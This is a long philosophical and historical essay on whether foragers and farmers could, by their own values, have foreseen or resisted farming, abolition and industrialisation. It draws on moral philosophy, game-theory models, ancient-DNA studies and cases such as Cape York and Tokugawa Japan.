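The slaveholder might try to stop at the third step by answering that his concerns give reasons only to him. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, argued against this with the example of a stranger who asks his tormentor, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor would dislike it and also resent it, which means he would think the other person had a reason to stop. He therefore has to admit that the stranger's pain gives him a reason to stop too.

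The slaveholder could also answer that his concerns count because he is a free citizen. This answer is harder to refute, especially on Williams's reading of the Greeks. If a captured Athenian thought of his enslavement as terrible luck, he might feel despair without resentment, and the argument about the tormentor depends on resentment. Korsgaard has probably shown that a slaveholder who resents being ill-treated is inconsistent, but not that every slaveholder was.

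Korsgaard's argument rules out only some forms of ancestor worship. The Shang kings, who ruled northern China until about 1046 BC, killed captives as offerings to their ancestors, and nobody who respects every person's capacity to value things could approve of that. But such respect neither requires nor forbids leaving rice on a grave. People who reasoned as Korsgaard recommends could therefore agree about slavery and still disagree about what they owe the dead.

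### Learning from a rival tradition

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre denied that anyone can think outside all traditions. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that people can nevertheless discover, by their own tradition's standards, that a rival is better. This can happen when their tradition stops making progress on problems its members recognize. If the rival's ideas solve those problems and explain why the old tradition could not, they have good reason to adopt the rival tradition.

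MacIntyre offered an explanation for Aristotle's mistake about slaves. Masters saw that their slaves lacked initiative and judgment, and took this as proof that nature had made them for slavery. MacIntyre answered that domination itself produces these traits. A follower of Aristotle could readily accept this, because Aristotle taught that people acquire their characters through what they repeatedly do. Rejecting slavery would then make him more faithful to Aristotle's wider philosophy.

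The philosopher Charles Taylor proposed a related test in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993). Moving from one moral view to another is a gain if it clears up a confusion or takes account of something the person had been ignoring, so we can compare the two views without a neutral standard. Taylor noted that even the Nazis claimed their victims were dangerous or not fully human, rather than attack the ban on murder directly. Critics who share a principle with their opponents can argue against the excuse for breaking it.

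British abolitionists did this. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Buyers already professed that all men were brothers, so they only had to admit that this man was one. Five years later Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade. Most Britons still lived in the countryside, so this is some of the best evidence that farmer-era values could lead to abolition.

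Chinese ancestor worship also changed from within. Mencius, an early follower of Confucius, reported that Confucius had cursed whoever first buried human figurines with the dead, because they looked like people. Followers of a tradition that had once included human sacrifice came to object even to imitations of it, but they kept worshipping their ancestors. In the twentieth century the communist government suppressed many of the rites. Many families resumed them once the pressure eased, and in 2008 the government made Qingming, the spring festival for sweeping graves, a public holiday. Families would have had little reason to return to the rites if they had given them up because they had found a better answer to their own questions.

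*Traditional Morality and Sacred Values* argues that people reach what is universal in morality only through a particular tradition, and it defends the more hopeful view that traditions converge. MacIntyre thought instead that two traditions could each go on meeting its own standards indefinitely without either defeating the other. That may be true of people who tend their ancestors' graves and people who don't.

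### Can one person know enough?

An ideal advisor has to compare ways of life, but the philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single person could know what living each of them is like. For example, someone who knows what city life is like can't experience the life of an Amish woman as she does, because she knows of no other way to live. Sobel considered letting the advisor live each life in turn, but then memories of the earlier lives would affect how the advisor experienced the later ones. He also considered making the advisor forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he doubted that someone who suddenly remembered thousands of lives would be fit to advise anyone.

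Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a person's temperament and concerns affect which facts she notices and how much they move her. To appreciate every possible life, she would have to change so much that it would be unclear why her original self should take the new self's advice. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem when he wondered whether Fred would recognize the educated men he might become.

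These objections are weaker for slavery than for whole ways of life. To judge slavery, a Roman landowner only needed to know what a slave's life was like, and Rome's many former slaves could have told him. The objections are much stronger for ancestor worship. Someone who has always felt his grandfather watching over the fields knows something that a modern city dweller cannot learn by reading about it, and a person who has lived both lives may no longer be able to feel it.

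The order in which people consider things may also affect what they conclude. Suppose a farmer believes that his ancestors would never have approved of a grave wrong, and that making people suffer for one's own comfort is a grave wrong. Then he learns that his ancestors approved of slavery because it made them comfortable, so he has to give up one of these beliefs. He holds both equally strongly and will drop one as soon as it becomes weaker than the other. Hearing a slave's story would strengthen his belief about suffering, and a festival for the dead would strengthen his trust in his ancestors by the same amount. If he hears the story first, he stops trusting his ancestors' judgment and condemns slavery. If the festival comes first, he decides that such suffering is not a grave wrong, and the story doesn't change his mind later because he has already dropped the belief it would have strengthened.

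Both farmers start with the same values, know the same facts and end up with consistent beliefs. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases by proposing to leave options open where there is large *spread*, his term for unpredictability in what a person would want. He could also accept several different endpoints as long as people would live well in all of them. The own-values test is stricter, because each farmer would regard the other's conclusion as a corruption of the values they both began with. Where order matters this much, there may be no fact about what the original farmer's values implied.

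### Moral progress or the effect of wealth?

Over the past few centuries people in many different cultures have turned against slavery, torture and the subjection of women. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that the best explanation is that people gradually recognized moral truths. If he is right, those truths already held in early farming societies, and farmers who thought hard enough could have reached the same conclusions.

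Hanson disagrees and argues that new attitudes result less from moral progress than from people adapting to new situations. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) supports him with a dialogue comparing moral change to changes in clothing fashion. Nobody thinks fashions change because people discover the objectively correct way to dress. In the dialogue, growing wealth explains the change in clothes, and one speaker quotes Hanson to argue that it also explains the change in morals, since nations tend to adopt these values as they get richer.

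In Overcoming Bias' *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Hanson attributes industrial-era values to wealth rather than cultural selection. He accepts that selection shaped the values of foragers and farmers, who were poor and had many generations to compete. But industry has existed for fewer than a dozen generations, and surveys suggest that the same people changed their values rather than being replaced by more successful nations. Hanson concludes that human values have always depended on wealth.

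If he is right, the farmer already had a disposition to become more liberal when rich, but may not have approved of it. Someone who wants a coat only in winter cares about the same things all year, but a soldier who loses his courage after a year of comfort has changed what he cares about, and may have feared he would. Aristotle's remark about shuttles treats slavery like the coat, as something people want only while they need it. But farmer-era moralists often described wealth as corrupting, as the soldier might describe comfort. Sallust blamed luxury for Rome's moral decline, and in Deuteronomy Moses warns the Israelites that they may forget God once they have eaten well and built fine houses. A farmer who agreed with Moses would want to prevent wealth from making his descendants less pious.

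The timing of abolition suggests that argument alone did not produce it. Around 380 the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached against owning slaves, asking what price could buy a person made in God's image. Christians had this argument more than 1,400 years before Wedgwood's medallion, but most of them went on accepting slavery. A generation after Gregory, Augustine explained slavery as a punishment for sin. Since the argument had hardly changed, something else must have made people readier to accept it.

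That something need not have been irrational. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson, a philosopher, describes moral inquiry as a search for principles that everybody could will together. Masters who discuss slavery only with other masters are badly placed to find such principles. Few people in eighteenth-century Britain owned slaves, so most had little to lose by listening, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of what they had been through. If self-interest had kept earlier Christians from following their own principle, a change that weakened the influence of self-interest helped people reason better, whatever its cause.

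The cost of suppressing the Atlantic slave trade also counts against a purely self-interested explanation. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it came to nearly 2 percent of Britain's national income each year for about sixty years. Hanson could reply that only a rich country would have paid so much for its principles. But he would then be conceding that Britons held those principles and that wealth let them act on them.

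In his Oxford thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), Nathan Cofnas explains the liberal trend differently. He argues that many people favor liberal values because they benefit from them, and that prosperous societies are better at suppressing violence and make it easier for people to empathize with others. Cofnas argues that neither process tracks moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks, so the convergence Huemer points to is not evidence for such truths. He adds that it isn't evidence against them either.

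Railton had used a similar mechanism to argue for the opposite conclusion. A society that ignores some of its members' interests tends to face discontent and unrest, and he thought this pressure could push its norms toward taking everyone's interests into account. Cofnas also thinks norms are less stable when they frustrate many people's impulses, because people resist them. But he sees that resistance as a matter of who has power, rather than as a sign that the society has got something wrong, as Railton does.

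Both explanations suggest that societies will treat slavery and ancestor worship differently. Slaves can run away, rebel and publish their life stories, but the dead cannot resist when their descendants neglect them. The decline of ancestor worship is therefore much weaker evidence that a society corrected a mistake than the decline of slavery is. The same is true of declining reverence for gods and sacred land.

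### Evolution and moral truth

The philosopher Sharon Street made a more general argument against objective moral truths in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, for instance by favoring parents who thought they should care for their children. Someone who believes in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes could say that selection had nothing to do with those truths, but then our values would match them only by an enormous coincidence. Or they could say that selection favored ancestors who perceived the truths, but then they need to explain how perceiving them helped people survive. Street thinks it is simpler to say that certain values led people to behave in ways that left more descendants, whether or not the values were true.

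Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer replied in 2012 that her argument does not undermine the principle of universal benevolence, which requires giving everyone's good equal weight. They thought people must have reached this principle through reason, because natural selection would hardly favor those who treated strangers like their own children. Cofnas answers that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative, so if they can undermine other moral beliefs, a speculative explanation of universal benevolence can undermine it too, and he offers one. His standard seems too easy to meet, because a clever writer could invent a possible explanation for almost any belief.

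Korsgaard avoids Street's dilemma in another way, because her view does not need moral truths that exist apart from anyone's reasoning. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she argues that evolutionary accounts pay too little attention to people's ability to act because they think they ought to. Selection may explain why a father loves his son more than a slave's son, but this doesn't mean he can't ask whether he should act on that feeling. Her Kantian argument starts from this kind of question.

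It also hardly weakens the own-values test, which doesn't depend on whether a society's values were true. Street's view makes the test more important, because she holds that a person's reasons depend entirely on what follows from their own values. In a 2009 paper she imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and accepted the disturbing conclusion that he would have reason to torture people. A perfectly consistent slaveholder would likewise have reason to prevent abolition. Street doubts that real people are like this, and the slaveholders who told each other that slavery was good for the slaves certainly weren't.

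### Would Plato be persuaded?

Lantz paraphrased a conversation in which Scott Aaronson suggested that Plato would adjust to the present within about a decade. Aaronson is probably right, but Plato's values might change along with his knowledge, like those of the Egyptian who spends ten years in Chicago. If Plato would have adjusted just as well to an empire that enslaved everyone but its priests, his contentment in a modern city would not show that his original values, thought through, led to ours.

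Aaronson's prediction is good evidence that Plato's original values support modern ones only if Plato would be much less likely to adjust if his values opposed modern ones. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that his values support modern ones, and that if they do, he has a 95 percent chance of adjusting within ten years. If he would have a 90 percent chance of adjusting even if his values opposed modern ones, seeing him adjust should raise our estimate only to about 51 percent. If that chance were only 30 percent, seeing him adjust should raise our estimate to 76 percent.

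We could learn more by asking Plato for his reasons and checking whether he would have accepted them when he arrived. He might need no persuading that women should be able to hold public office. In the *Republic* he argued that women with the right abilities should be educated as rulers alongside men. He thought that bearing rather than begetting children was no more relevant to ruling than baldness is to making shoes. He would have to give up his low opinion of most women's abilities, but he could use his own principle to do so.

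Plato, however, opposed democracy. He thought rule by the many meant rule by the ignorant and tended to end in tyranny. He might accept evidence that modern democracies are more stable than the Athens that executed his teacher Socrates. But if, after ten years of living in a modern democracy, he enjoyed voting and had stopped worrying about ignorant voters, he would have got used to democracy without answering his own objection.

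Plato's *Republic* has an image for this problem. A prisoner who leaves a dark cave for the sunlight is dazzled at first, and a person who goes back into the cave can't see at first either, but in both cases their eyes adjust. If we saw Plato only after he had adjusted to the modern world, we couldn't tell whether he had moved into the light or back into the cave.

### Different reasons for foragers and farmers

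These accounts imply different things for a forager who might have prevented the farmer era and for a farmer who might have prevented the industrial era.

| View | Forager | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal-advisor theories | Strong reason to resist slavery and kings, but perhaps not gardens | Good reason to welcome abolition, though perhaps also to protect the rites |
| Korsgaard | Reason to resist domination, including men's domination of women in the band | Reason to welcome abolition, but free to keep the rites |
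| MacIntyre and Taylor | Reason to adopt farmers' values only if they solved a problem foragers recognized | Reason to accept abolition because it removed an inconsistency, but no similar reason to drop the rites |
| Moral realism | Reason to resist whatever was truly wrong, for foragers who wanted above all to do right | The same, so the answer depends on which values are true |
| Street | Whatever follows from each forager's own values | Reason to prevent abolition only for a consistent slaveholder |

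Even if moral realism is true, the wrongness of slavery would give a farmer a reason to oppose it, by his own values, only if he wanted to do what was right, whatever that turned out to be. Most farmers probably did want this in some sense, since they believed the gods or the ancestors knew better than they did. But they would also have wanted proof that a critic of slavery knew better than the gods.

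None of these views makes it likely that foragers would have come to accept kings by thinking through their own values. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, Cofnas argues that majority coalitions in early human bands deliberately shaped their norms to protect people's autonomy and promote the common good. A forager who had spent his life helping to humble bullies had already thought about chiefs and rejected them. Korsgaard also suggested that the farming era was an aberration, according to the review of Morris's book. If so, reflective foragers might have approved of more in the industrial era than in the farming era, including an equality between men and women that their own bands fell short of.

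Foragers could still have had good reason to prevent farming. Most of the roughly 400 generations since farming began lived under values that a thoughtful forager would have condemned. A forager who cared about his descendants' freedom would not have sacrificed the freedom of nearly all of them for the sake of the last ten generations, unless he cared mainly about the very distant future and believed that people could reach a freer, richer world only through farming.

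## Could anyone have foreseen the change and stopped it?

Foragers could have acted on a reason to prevent farming only if they had foreseen it, and the first people to grow cereals almost certainly did not. Most people who saw industry begin did not foresee what it would lead to either, even though they had books, statistics and professional economists.

### How slowly farming began

Ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when they ripen, and the seeds fall to the ground. Domesticated ears hold their seeds until someone threshes them. When people cut ripe stalks and sow part of what they bring home, they favor the few plants whose ears stay whole, because more of those seeds reach the basket. After enough harvests, the crop can no longer spread without people, even if nobody intends it.

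The change seems to have been slow, though archaeologists once thought it was rapid. *Human-Plant Coevolution* recounts finds suggesting that people cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before domesticating them, and that the new traits could take thousands more to become fixed. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* puts the whole process at 3,000 to 4,000 years for wheat and barley in southwest Asia. Suppose the share of ears that held their seeds rose from a tenth to nine tenths over 2,000 years. That is an average of one percentage point per 25-year generation, which no farmer would have noticed.

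Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, studied charred plant remains from two sites in southern Jordan. At both, the barley and wheat harvested before 8700 BC were still wild. By about 7500 BC, people at one of the sites were growing domesticated kinds. Yet the barley grains there were about as large in the early period as in the later one. Carbon isotopes in single grains suggest that the larger ones grew bigger because they had more water, and the weeds found among the crops suggest that the early growers did not till the soil every year. They may have done little more than protect wild stands from grazing and occasionally resow them.

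A band that wanted to forbid farming in 9000 BC would therefore have had trouble saying what to forbid. The first cities and kings appeared more than five thousand years later.

Not everyone accepts that domestication was slow and partly unconscious. *When half is more than the whole* questions how archaeologists have counted shattering and non-shattering ears, and treats growing seed size as an improvement that farmers made after domestication. If that is right, early farmers may have known exactly which plants they wanted, but they could still have chosen barley that stays on the stalk without foreseeing that their descendants would pay taxes in barley.

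### What observers of early industry predicted

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when water-powered cotton mills were already running in Derbyshire. He divided economic history into four stages: hunting and gathering, herding, farming and trade (Svizzero and Tisdell 2015, *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*). He had no stage for industry. In his lectures of the 1760s, he also said that slavery would almost certainly never disappear from the world as a whole, because people love to dominate others. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888.

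Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would always use up any gain in food. This described the farmer era fairly well, but it was ceasing to be true just as he published it. England's population more than tripled over the next century, and wages rose.

A few people did foresee some of the change. In 1794 the French philosopher Condorcet predicted equal rights for women, the end of slavery, much longer lives and deliberate limits on family size. In 1815 the mill owner Robert Owen warned that manufacturing was giving the British a new character, devoted to gain, and asked Parliament to intervene. Four years later Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills but appointed no inspectors to enforce the law.

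A devout farmer who read Condorcet would have found many predictions to dread, but no particular reason to believe Condorcet rather than Malthus, who wrote his essay partly to refute him. By the time Owen could point to actual changes in how people behaved, the factories employed tens of thousands of workers and their owners had allies in Parliament.

### Did values change first, or the economy?

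Even someone who foresaw the new values might not have been able to stop them without stopping farming too. In replies to comments on his forum post, Garfinkel argued that people's values changed largely because their technology and economy had changed, and that they had not taken up farming because they had become less egalitarian or fonder of slavery. If he is right, a band that took up farming could not have relied on teaching to keep its members equal.

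One commenter objected that cultures also differ for reasons other than their material conditions. Vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last, noting that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. But he thought technology mattered more over longer periods. He guessed that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from the average society of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it actually did. His reasoning resembles Morris's account of cultural selection.

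Garfinkel's guess is plausible, but it concerns the average society. People who care most about not killing animals may keep that value through enormous economic changes, as many Jains have. Preserving equality was harder for foragers who cared most about it, but not hopeless at first, since many farming villages seem to have stayed fairly equal for a thousand years or more.

Some value changes may have come before farming. Popular Archaeology's *Private property, not productivity, precipitated Neolithic agricultural revolution* reports on a paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* that disputes the usual account, in which farming made work more productive and so encouraged private property. If private property came first, foragers would have had a custom of sharing to defend. Someone who has to share his harvest with everyone has little reason to spend months growing it, so a band that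 kept shaming people for keeping private stores might have held farming back among its own members, though not among its neighbors.

### Two bands in a valley

Suppose two bands share a valley, and each decides whether to forage or farm. The table gives the food each band gets, with the first band's share listed first.

| | Second band forages | Second band farms |
|---|---|---|
| First band forages | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
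| First band farms | 12, 2 | 6, 6 |

If one band farms while its neighbor forages, it grows in numbers and takes over the neighbor's hunting grounds. If both farm, they have to guard their fields against each other. Each band does better by farming, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 12 instead of 10 if the other forages, and 6 instead of 2 if the other farms. So both farm and get 6, although both would prefer to forage and get 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

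Foresight doesn't help here. Both bands could know every number in the table and still end up farming.

Rowthorn and Seabright (2010), in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, built a fuller model to explain why farming spread although early farmers ate worse than foragers. Each of two groups divides its labor among hunting, farming and warfare, which includes both stealing food and guarding it. A group that spends labor l on hunting produces

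l^(1−α) / (1 − α)

units of food, where α is between 0 and 1, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. The same labor spent on farming produces f times as much. The groups then steal from each other, and their success depends on how much labor each spends on warfare.

If farm produce is sufficiently easier to steal than game, better farming can leave both groups with less to eat. In one simulation, consumption falls as farming productivity (f) rises to 1.21, when each group spends a third of its labor on warfare. Improvements in farming leave people better fed only beyond that point. In another example, a group that adopts a small improvement gains 2.51 units of food per unit of improvement, while its neighbor loses 2.87. If both adopt it, each loses 0.36.

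Rowthorn and Seabright cite early fortifications as evidence that farmers put a lot of labor into defense. Their examples include the walls of Jericho and a huge ditch that people there cut into the rock without metal tools. The archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef argued in 1986 that Jericho's first wall protected the settlement from floods and mud rather than raiders. Time spent watching fields leaves almost no trace, so it is hard to say whether early farmers devoted anything close to a third of their labor to it.

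Bands can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma. If they meet year after year, each can promise to forage as long as the other does, and to farm forever if the other breaks the promise. A band that breaks it gets 12 units of food once and 6 every year afterwards, instead of 10 every year. Keeping the promise is better for a band if it values next year's food more than a third as much as this year's.

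Disliking farming also helps. Suppose each band dislikes farming as much as losing 3 units of food. Farming next to foragers is then worth 9, so each band would rather forage as long as the other does. But next to farmers, farming is worth 3 and foraging 2, so a band that expects its neighbor to farm will farm too. Only a band that disliked farming by more than 4 units would keep foraging whatever its neighbor did, and if the neighbor farmed, it would have to survive on 2 units of food.

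### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi applies similar reasoning to the whole world. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, because people chose it.

The main historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land. When farmers and foragers fought over territory, the farmers therefore tended to win, and the foragers had to move away, die or become farmers. Assadi objects to Diamond's phrase "worst mistake" on the ground that nobody chose farming for humanity. Three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

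- A *world government* could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead somewhere people don't want to go.
- *Strong coordination* would let separate groups hold one another to an agreement without a government above them.
- *Strong defensive advantage* would let each group ignore its competitors because they could not conquer it.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then

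P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G, no C)

where E is an evolutionary future, G a world government, C strong coordination and D strong defensive advantage. The product is only a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to prevent the outcome. Someone who gives each condition an even chance, supposing that the earlier ones fail, must put the probability of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more.

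#### 8000 BC

The first factor was 1, since there was no world government and no way to create one. The second was almost 1. Neighboring bands might have managed a local agreement, as fishers did in Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licenses, drew lots for fishing spots, moved to the next spot each day and policed the system themselves. But they all knew one another, and foragers in the Levant could not have made such an agreement with people in China or Mexico because they did not know those places existed.

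Rowthorn and Seabright count at least seven places where people took up farming independently, and *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven. According to *Unravelling domestication*, these places range from tropical forests to deserts and high mountains. If everyone in the Levant had given up growing barley, people in China would still have planted millet and rice.

An agreement would also have had to last. Suppose that 100 bands in one region agree not to farm, and that each has a 99 percent chance of keeping the agreement for a generation. The chance that all 100 keep it is about 37 percent for one generation and about 1 in 23,000 for ten.

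The answer for 8000 BC therefore depends almost entirely on defense. Assadi gives the example of the Andamanese, foragers whose islands in the Indian Ocean farmers could not reach for thousands of years. Cold and drought kept farmers out of other places. Svizzero and Tisdell report that foragers still occupied a third of the world's land in AD 1500, including all of Australia and most of North America, though they were by then only 1 percent of the world's people.

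Whether this counts as success depends on what foragers cared about. An Andamanese woman who wanted her descendants to live as she did got what she wanted for several hundred generations, but if she also wanted the rest of humanity to keep foraging, living on an island gave her no way to bring that about.

#### AD 1750

Governments in 1750 were far more powerful than any chief in 8000 BC, but they did not cooperate. Britain and France were at war until 1748 and again by 1756. Britain did try to stop the spread of industry, though only to keep the profits. By 1781 its laws forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate and merchants to export textile machinery. Samuel Slater memorized the design of the new spinning machines, sailed to America in 1789 and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island.

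Defense was also getting harder. Assadi writes that industrialization raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated a smaller rise, from about 3 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870. Even the smaller rise was enough for Britain to threaten much larger countries. In 1841, for example, the British steamship *Nemesis* helped destroy a fleet of Chinese war junks.

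In one respect, however, prevention was more feasible in 1750 than in 8000 BC. Factory industry began only in Britain, where Parliament could have outlawed cotton mills. Historians disagree about whether another country, such as France, would soon have built them instead, so a British ban might have delayed industry by decades or by centuries. But landowners and merchants controlled Parliament, and they expected to profit from the mills.

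Assadi's formula also assumes that competition produces a world that almost no one wants. This is reasonable for mobile foragers facing kingdoms, but much less so for farmers facing a world in which nearly all their children would survive. If we are 95 percent sure that none of the three conditions held in 1750, but only 50 percent sure that almost no farmer would have chosen the industrial world, the probability that industry produced an evolutionary future is a little under one half, assuming the two judgments are independent.

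Competition doesn't determine everything, so people who couldn't stop industry might still have influenced which laws and beliefs accompanied it. Assadi cites constitutions and religions as choices with lasting effects. In 1787 John Adams expected America's new institutions to last for thousands of years, and warned that if they began wrongly, Americans would find the right path again only by accident.

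### When newcomers replaced foragers

In the two-band game, both bands survive and choose how to live, but many European foragers may never have had that choice. Comparisons of DNA from each region's last foragers and first farmers show that, in most of Europe, the farmers descended mainly from people who came from elsewhere. This is called *population replacement*, where a region's way of life changes because newcomers displace the residents, not because the residents change their minds.

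In *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) analyzed the DNA of 100 people who lived in Denmark over a span of 7,300 years. From about 10,500 to 5,900 years ago, the foragers there stayed genetically very similar, although their tools changed several times. When farming reached Denmark, more than a thousand years after it reached central Europe, ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly. People with ancestors from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, arrived with crops and livestock. Food from the land replaced seafood as the main source of protein, and the newcomers began to clear the forest.

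These farmers had between 10 and 35 percent forager ancestry, but they brought most of it from elsewhere in Europe. Denmark's own foragers contributed less than about 10 percent, and only to some of the farmers. About a thousand years later, a second group of newcomers replaced the farmers almost as completely. The newcomers got 60 to 85 percent of their ancestry from herders of the eastern steppe and only 3 to 18 percent from earlier Scandinavian farmers.

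Britain's history is similar. In 2019, Selina Brace and colleagues compared 6 British foragers with 67 early farmers and found that the farmers had little local forager ancestry outside western Scotland.

Farmers can replace foragers without killing them. Suppose 1,000 farmers settle beside 1,000 foragers, and the farmers increase by 1 percent a year while the foragers' numbers stay the same. After 220 years there are about 9,000 farmers. If the two groups then merge, their descendants have only about 10 percent forager ancestry. Allentoft and colleagues don't know how Denmark's foragers disappeared. Local forager ancestry becomes more common among the farmers only after about 500 years, which suggests that some foragers survived nearby and joined them late.

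Svizzero and Tisdell describe another explanation, in which northern foragers traded raw materials to farmers for food on worsening terms, until most had to give up foraging. In this account, the foragers entered the trade willingly and did not foresee how it would end. This would be a good example of failed foresight, but it doesn't fit the DNA evidence well. If most Danish foragers had become farmers, the later farming population should have much more forager ancestry than it does.

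At least one man adopted the farmers' way of life. Dragsholm Man, who lived around the time farming arrived, had local forager ancestry but ate what the farmers ate. His people buried him with farmers' goods.

Most Danish foragers, though, were in danger of losing their land and having few grandchildren, rather than of having grandchildren who admired chiefs or stored grain. Strictly speaking, this was not value drift, because no society changed its values. The foragers needed more people, better weapons, or land that farmers couldn't use, and teaching their children more carefully would not have helped.

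This makes their success more impressive and their reason to resist simpler. Even a forager who saw nothing wrong with farming would probably not have wanted his people to disappear, so he did not need to compare the two ways of life. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that a rich coast supported an unusually dense population, and that experience of fighting helped the foragers defend their territory. If so, the foragers of Denmark had something like Assadi's defensive advantage for about forty generations.

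### Foragers who became farmers

The newcomers' ancestors had also been foragers. In 2019 Michal Feldman and colleagues found that early farmers in central Anatolia got roughly 80 to 90 percent of their ancestry from people who had foraged there thousands of years earlier. *The Neolithic Revolution and Human Societies* (Svizzero and Tisdell, 2014) describes how the Natufians, settled foragers in the Levant, gathered wild cereals long before anyone domesticated them. In these places a society's values could change while its families stayed where they were.

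Some European foragers also stayed where they were. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* analyzes DNA from 56 people and finds no population turnover along the lower Dnipro, in Ukraine, for the 4,000 years up to the end of the Neolithic. This is a weaker example of foragers taking up farming than it sounds, because archaeologists there date the Neolithic from the first pottery, and many of these people still lived largely by fishing.

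A society could also go back from farming to foraging. Svizzero and Tisdell mention Polynesian settlers of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, who did so because their tropical crops would not grow there. This was possible because they had no farming neighbors to take their land.

The people in the best position to stop farming therefore had the least idea what it would become. Around 9000 BC, the few families who lived above a valley in Jordan could have left the wild barley alone, though they would have had less food, but they had no reason to think it would lead to kings. Denmark's foragers later knew much more about farming, and their imported stone axes suggest that they traded with farmers across the Baltic. But by then farmers had been living in central Europe for more than a thousand years, and the foragers could not have reversed that by any decision of their own.

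## What happened to societies that tried to hold change back?

Denmark's foragers kept farming out for about forty generations but left no account of why. Other societies resisted large changes more recently, and they or their neighbors sometimes recorded why.

| Society | What people resisted | Reasons given | Means | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers of Cape York, Australia | Gardening | Food grows without planting | Not copying their neighbors | Over 1,000 years, until British settlement |
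| Andaman Islanders | Landings by outsiders | Mostly unknown | Arrows, distance and, later, Indian law | Thousands of years, and on one island until today |
| Tokugawa Japan | Christianity and most foreign contact | Loyalty and public order | Bans, licenses and control of ports | About 215 years |
| Habsburg and Russian emperors | Railways and factories | Fear of revolution | Refusing permission | About 55 and 30 years |
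| The Amish | Cars, grid electricity and much else | Humility and a close community | Church rules and shunning | Over a century so far |

### Gardening across the Torres Strait

Cape York, the northeastern tip of Australia, is about 150 kilometers from New Guinea, with a chain of islands in between. Rising seas flooded the land bridge about 8,000 years ago. New Guineans have gardened for thousands of years. *Second Only to the Sea*, an account of excavations on Mabuyag, one of those islands, reports that people there grew bananas more than a thousand years ago, but the people of Cape York continued to hunt, fish and gather.

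They had plenty of contact with their neighbors. According to Wasef, Wrobel and colleagues (2021), in *A contextualised review of genomic evidence for gene flow events*, they adopted outrigger canoes, harpoons and multi-pronged spears from the north. The DNA evidence suggests these spread by trade and imitation rather than migration. Their lack of gardens looks like a choice, since people who could copy an outrigger canoe could probably have copied a garden. But they may not have seen much gardening. Keen (2021), in *Foragers or Farmers*, cites the geographer David Harris's observation that islanders relied less on gardens and more on foraging the farther south they lived.

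Nobody seems to have recorded what Cape York people thought of the islanders' gardens. The closest evidence is remarks about planting in general, which the anthropologist Peter Sutton and the archaeologist Keryn Walshe collected in *Farmers or Hunter-Gatherers?* (2021). Godfrey (2021) quotes several of them in *Spiritual Management of the Cosmos*. In 1974, Harris asked Johnny Flinders, a Cape York man, why his people did not sow food plants, and he answered, "No, he grow himself!" Farther west, in Arnhem Land, a missionary was worrying about his dying plants, and a woman told him that the Ancestral Beings had left food for her people, who only had to collect it when it was ripe. People on Bathurst Island thought missionaries were wasting good yams by burying them, and advised them to sing and dance for the spirits instead.

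Some of these reasons concern work and others concern who provides food. A person who only wanted to avoid the work would accept food that someone else had farmed. *Gardens of discontent* (Hunter, Onnis and Pritchard, 2014) reports that flour from settlers' stores quickly changed what people ate, and freed women from gathering starchy plants and soaking the poison out of cycad nuts. This suggests that the amount of work mattered a great deal to the women who did most of it. Sutton and Walshe put more weight on belief. According to The Conversation's *How the Dark Emu debate limits representation of Aboriginal people in Australia*, they hold that Aboriginal people consciously resisted the settlers' gardening. But refusing to work in a missionary's garden may reflect an objection to the missionary rather than to gardening.

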